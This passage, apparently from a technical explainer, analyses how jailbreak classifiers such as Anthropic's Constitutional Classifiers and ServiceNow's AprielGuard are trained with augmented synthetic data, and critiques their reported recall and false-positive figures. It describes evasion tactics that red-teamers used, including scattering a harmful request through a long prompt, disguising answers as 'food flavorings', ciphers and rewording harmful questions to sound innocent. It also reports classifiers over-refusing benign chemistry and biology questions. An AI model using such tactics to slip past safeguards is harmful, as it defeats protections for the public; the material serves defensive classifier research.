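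Most of that improvement seems to come from catching more attacks. The rounded figures imply that the classifier missed at least 26 of the 114 attacks after single-pass training and at most 28 after the full process. They also imply between 0 and 23 false positives among the 467 safe queries with a single pass, and between 0 and 31 with the full process. The extra rounds of generation could therefore have raised or lowered the false-positive rate, and Lakara and colleagues don't report which.

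## Combining transformations in a large training set

Most of the studies described so far tested one or two kinds of augmentation. Developers of classifiers for large services often combine many kinds. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* is one of the fullest public accounts of this approach. The researchers trained one classifier to read prompts and another to read replies as the main model writes them. In their main experiments on training data, both classifiers looked only for help with chemical weapons.

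### From written rules to training examples

The work starts with a constitution, a list of written rules about which content is harmful and which is harmless. The harmful rules cover acquiring, making and using the most dangerous chemicals. The harmless rules cover:

- ordinary chemistry, such as school lessons and cooking
- harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as help with phishing
- harmless requests on other subjects, such as gardening

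Phishing counts as harmless here only because these classifiers have a single job. The researchers then turn the rules into training data:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, writes requests for each category in the rules.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless replies to each request. Another model removes any refusals.
3. The researchers transform the requests and replies through translation, paraphrase, known jailbreak techniques and changes to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the main model). They also apply several of these in combination.
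4. They add large pools of harmless text, which they collected from contractors and not from users' conversations.

Some versions also include attacks from automated red teaming, in which a language model invents new jailbreaks from descriptions of known techniques.

Proliferation starts from an observed jailbreak, but here even the seeds are synthetic, so the developer can generate a new request almost as easily as another copy of an old one.

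Most copies can inherit their seed's label, since a harmless chemistry lesson is still harmless when translated into French. Ciphers are an exception because the researchers instruct the input classifier to flag any attempt to teach the main model a code, whatever the hidden message. If $T$ is a transformation of this kind, $y^*(T(x)) = 1$ even for a benign seed with $y^*(x) = 0$, so the copy needs a new label. This policy is reasonable for a weapons safeguard, because a classifier may be unable to decode the message, but it also blocks people playing with ciphers for fun.

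### What the scaling experiment measured

To test whether more variety helps, the researchers trained classifiers with different numbers of transformations and measured recall at a fixed false-positive limit. Recall generally rose with the number of transformations. These runs used a quarter of the relative training tokens, so the effect could be larger or smaller with the full training set. If every run used the same amount of data, as this description suggests, the improvement came from variety rather than volume. The result of Peng and colleagues' control was consistent with this.

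The experiment doesn't isolate the effects of paraphrase, translation or templates. If a developer adds these in that order and recall rises sharply at the third step, templates may be especially useful, or any third transformation might have helped as much. The word "generally" also allows for the possibility that some additions did nothing.

Separating the effects of eight transformations by testing every combination would require $2^8 = 256$ classifiers. A smaller design trains 18: one with all eight transformations, one with none, eight with one transformation removed, and eight with only one. Removing one at a time isn't enough because paraphrase and back-translation have similar effects, so removing either might hardly matter even if removing both would.

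Larger classifiers and more training data also raised recall in the researchers' experiments. The researchers varied each of the three separately, so the results don't show which would give a developer with a fixed budget the most recall for the money.

### The test on unused transformations

For the main test, the researchers built jailbreak attempts around ten requests for information about chemical weapons. They set aside 5,681 attempts that used only techniques and transformations absent from the training pipeline, including some designed to get past classifiers. With both classifiers, the system blocked 95% of these attempts, compared with 14% for the same main model without classifiers.

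This is strong evidence that the classifiers can handle unfamiliar transformations. However, the comparison is with using no classifier, so it doesn't show how much augmentation contributed. A classifier trained on the plain synthetic requests might have blocked many of the same attempts.

The test is also less precise than its size suggests. With ten requests, there are about 568 attempts per request. Even a weak correlation of 0.05 between attempts at the same request would give a design effect of

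$$1 + (568-1)\times 0.05 \approx 29$$

The test would then be as informative as about 195 independent attempts, with a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. That margin hardly matters when the gap is 81 points, but it would matter when comparing two augmentation recipes.

The researchers also chose the classifiers' thresholds to maximise recall on their jailbreak dataset. If that dataset included the held-out attempts, they partly tuned the system on its test data. Any boost to the test results was probably small, because they had only two thresholds to adjust.

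One check for label drift was to send each altered prompt to a helpful-only model and compare the reply with the reply to the unaltered request. Prompts were discarded if the two replies didn't overlap enough. A helpful-only model rarely refuses, so a mismatch usually means that the prompt lost its meaning or became unreadable. However, the check also removes prompts that are too garbled for this model but that a more capable one could understand.

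Surprisingly, output classifiers did better on the held-out attempts than on familiar ones. A transformation left out of training changes the prompt, but an output classifier sees only the reply, which may look ordinary. The researchers also suspect that the unfamiliar jailbreaks made the main model write worse replies that looked more suspicious.

### False positives on chemistry questions

The cost depends heavily on who is asking. The researchers measured it on a sample of ordinary conversations and on three sets of chemistry questions:

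| Benign prompts | Effect of the classifiers |
|---|---|
| 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai | 0.38 points more refusals |
| 1,000 chemistry-related queries from WildChat | 3.4 points more refusals |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark | 1.50% flagged |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level benchmark | 26.05% flagged |

The increase on Claude.ai is about 19 conversations. A chemist asking hard technical questions would find the system close to unusable, because it would flag one question in four. The researchers found that larger classifiers flagged fewer of these questions at the same level of recall, and they conclude that the smaller ones didn't understand the chemistry well enough. More transformations probably wouldn't fix this, because translating a school lesson into ten languages doesn't train a classifier to judge graduate chemistry.

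An earlier prototype refused far more traffic, about 44% on Claude.ai. It covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones. People spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break this version, and none of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. This result is little evidence of how well a system with a tolerable refusal rate would hold up, because a classifier that blocks nearly half of all traffic is bound to stop many attacks.

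The researchers later ran a sample of the same attacks against an improved version that refused about 1.74% of traffic. It let through even fewer of them than the prototype had, but nobody had designed these attacks to get past the improved version.

One of the most successful tactics was to reword a harmful question until it sounded innocent. Augmentation by paraphrase normally leaves the harmful meaning obvious, so it produces few examples like these. A developer could add them, but they resemble harmless questions, so their labels would need careful checking.

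### Removing the harmless examples

The researchers retrained the classifiers without the synthetic data from the harmless rules but kept the general pool of harmless text. Robustness, measured as recall within the false-positive limit, was much lower. They report that including the harmless-rule data improved robustness by over 40%, but don't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative gain.

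Harmless examples help a classifier catch attacks because they allow a lower threshold. Suppose a developer accepts false positives on 1% of benign prompts. With the harmless-rule data, perhaps only 1% of benign prompts score above 0.5, so the developer can set the threshold there. Without it, benign prompts such as chemistry lessons score higher, and the developer has to raise the threshold to 0.9 to stay within the limit. A jailbreak that scores 0.7 then gets through, although its score hasn't changed.

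In a further experiment, the researchers removed each of the three harmless categories in turn. Each removal lowered performance, especially for the output classifier, and no single category mattered most for both classifiers. In early experiments, they reduced false positives by finding subjects that a classifier refused too often, adding these to the harmless rules and retraining. Choosing benign examples this way takes little effort, because the classifier's mistakes show which subjects need more of them.

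Attacks generated by automated red teaming improved the prototype's classifiers, but the researchers left them out of the training data for the later chemical-weapons classifiers. Each batch of attacks came with a similar number of benign questions about dangerous subjects, and some of these questions were so close to what the rules define as harmful that they made the training data noisier.

When the researchers used this data, it generally made up less than 2% of the training examples. That share can still do damage if it contains most of the examples near the boundary between harmful and harmless. Many "successful" attacks produced a harmful reply that didn't answer the original question, and training on these lowered performance. Training on every successful attack made the classifiers refuse too much. The researchers therefore also filtered the attacks, keeping only those whose replies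 overlapped with a helpful-only model's answer to the plain question.

They published no figures for these red-teaming decisions, and they note that controlled experiments don't support all of their practical advice.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic described a new system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Further testing had exposed two weaknesses in the old design. Attackers could split a harmful request into pieces, scatter them through a long prompt and have the main model reassemble them. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings".

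More augmentation can't fully solve the second problem for a classifier that sees only the reply. The same sentence about flavourings might come from a cooking conversation or a disguised weapons conversation, and it would need a different label in each case. However it is trained, the classifier will produce the same output for both because its input is identical.

The researchers therefore introduced an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the reply together. They used their standard input classifier for this without special training, so the improvement came from a change in architecture rather than new data.

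To reduce compute, they then added a lightweight classifier that passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger one. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that reads the main model's internal activations, and the second stage combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier. The table compares the four systems. A "serious" jailbreak is one that answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

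| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Attack queries | Refusals on real traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final system had about a quarter as many serious jailbreaks per query as the old design. With so few jailbreaks, this could be luck. If both systems were equally easy to break, each of the 14 jailbreaks would have had a 22% chance of falling in the final system's share of the queries. The chance that at most one did is

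$$0.778^{14} + 14\times 0.222\times 0.778^{13} \approx 15\%$$

The systems also guarded different main models. The fall in computing cost is much too large to be chance.

Anthropic's own summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 2025 rate of 0.38%. The old design, as rebuilt for the new study, refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from that rate is about 32%. Most of the fall from 0.38% therefore came before the change of architecture. Stricter thresholds probably explain a good part of it. The researchers set the rebuilt system's thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat prompts, whereas the 2025 limits allowed up to 5% on single-turn prompts. The two studies also used different rules and traffic, so the exact contribution of the thresholds is unknown.

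These results don't show a gain from better augmentation, because all four systems followed the 2025 recipe for synthetic data and the researchers ran no experiment on the choice of transformations. The probe was trained on about a quarter of the dataset, and more examples didn't improve it. The researchers leave synthetic data aimed at the boundary between harmful and harmless to future work.

They did improve how the probe learns from the examples it has. A classifier that watches a reply as it appears must judge every partial reply, but the training label describes the whole exchange. The harmless opening of a harmful reply therefore inherits a harmful label, which is a form of label drift. If a harmful and a harmless reply share the same opening, ordinary training pushes the score for that opening towards 0.5. The researchers instead weight the loss at position $t$ by

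$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_{s}/\tau}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, averaged over 16 neighbouring tokens, and $\tau$ is a constant. Positions with low scores get little weight, so the probe can call the opening harmless without much penalty. At the same refusal rate, a probe with both the weighting and the averaging let through fewer attacks than a probe with only one of them.

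### Rewriting the rules for Claude Fable 5

Changing a classifier's rules can greatly affect its false positives. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed suspicious biology questions to a less capable model. Even "What is protein?" triggered this, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. In the company's tests, the number of biology questions passed to another model fell by about 85%, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*.

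Part of that fall may come from a change in what the classifier is supposed to block. The new version allows more everyday health questions and clinical tasks, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model. Anthropic says it tested whether the classifier still caught harmful content, but the report includes no recall figures. The episode suggests testing a classifier on plain examples before augmenting them, because if the rules label a harmless subject as harmful, each translation and paraphrase repeats the mistake.

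### AprielGuard's training mix

ServiceNow's *AprielGuard* (December 2025) is broader than Anthropic's classifiers. It gives each input one label for harmful content and another for adversarial attacks, which include jailbreaks and prompt injections. A harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper can therefore be labeled both "safe" and "adversarial".

The developers generate synthetic examples, remove near-duplicates and then augment what is left. The order matters because their filter discards any example whose embedding similarity to an existing one is above 0.7. Running it after augmentation would discard most good paraphrases.

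They describe the finished training set as balanced, but the combinations of labels are quite uneven:

| | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 71,972 | 21,076 |
| Not adversarial | 59,224 | 175,442 |

The odds that the content is unsafe are about 3.4 to 1 among adversarial examples and about 0.34 to 1 among the others. If a classifier learned these proportions exactly, an adversarial style alone would multiply its odds of "unsafe" by about ten. This imbalance encourages the kind of shortcut that matched benign examples are meant to prevent.

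On ten public collections of attacks, AprielGuard had a recall of 92% and a false-positive rate of 11%. Among models with similar recall, Granite Guardian 3.3 came closest in false positives, with a recall of 81% and a false-positive rate of 12%. AprielGuard's 11% comes from difficult test prompts, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.05% on real traffic. A developer would still need figures from ordinary use before deploying the model.

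AprielGuard's developers don't report a version trained without augmentation, so their results can't show whether augmentation helped. They don't list translation among their alterations, yet the classifier did about as well on machine-translated tests in most of eight other languages or regional varieties as it did in English, and slightly worse in Japanese. The base model's knowledge of widely used languages may explain the similar results, which probably wouldn't extend to Burmese or Swahili.

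### Copies, weights and thresholds

Neither Anthropic nor ServiceNow recommends a number of versions per seed, so developers have to find one by experiment. Suppose a developer can train on 60,000 examples, made from either 10,000 seeds in six versions each or 1,000 seeds in 60 versions each. If versions of the same seed have a correlation of 0.3, the design-effect formula gives the first set an effective size of about 24,000 independent examples and the second about 3,200. The formula is for estimating averages, so it is only a rough guide to training. Still, a few versions of many seeds look better than many versions of a few when a language model can write new seeds from a set of rules, though a developer who has only 50 real jailbreaks to use as seeds has less choice.

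The developer also has to decide how often each source of data appears in training. With a weight $w_j$ for each source $D_j$, such as originals, translations or automated attacks, the training loss is

$$L(\theta)=\sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_j}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big],\qquad \sum_j w_j=1$$

The share of wrong labels is a weighted average too. For example, a mix might contain 40% originals, 20% paraphrases, 20% translations and 20% prompts that went through three transformations. If their error rates are 0%, 2%, 5% and 14% respectively, then 4.2% of all labels are wrong, and two-thirds of the errors come from the last group. Replacing half of that group with originals lowers the total to 2.8%, but it also removes some of the most realistic examples, because attackers often combine techniques. Checking the labels in that group first is a better use of effort.

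Weights can also correct an imbalance like AprielGuard's. Counting each safe adversarial example about ten times would lower the odds that an adversarial example is unsafe to the same level as for the other examples. Adding new safe adversarial examples would be better, because such heavy repetition could lead the classifier to memorise the 21,076 it has.

The developer can keep adding transformations to the training set as long as recall improves on validation prompts made with transformations outside it. Validation prompts made with the training transformations would not show when to stop, because adding a transformation nearly always improves recall on prompts made the same way. The final test needs a third set of transformations, used neither for training nor for deciding how many to add.

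Thresholds come last. Anthropic's researchers chose the input threshold $t_{\text{in}}$ and the output threshold $t_{\text{out}}$ together:

$$\max_{t_{\text{in}},\,t_{\text{out}}}\ \text{TPR}(t_{\text{in}},t_{\text{out}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{FPR}_k(t_{\text{in}},t_{\text{out}})\le\alpha_k\ \text{ for each benign set } k$$

In 2025, the classifiers had to meet three limits on false positives. They could raise the false-positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. On single-turn WildChat prompts, the total rate could be at most 5%. No limit covered advanced chemistry, where the false-positive rate reached 26%. A service with many scientific users could add a fourth limit for its own set of technical questions and accept lower recall.

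The developer has to repeat this step after any change to the training mix. But a new threshold can't correct an imbalance within a single transformation, because one high enough to allow harmless role-plays would also allow harmful requests written in plain language.
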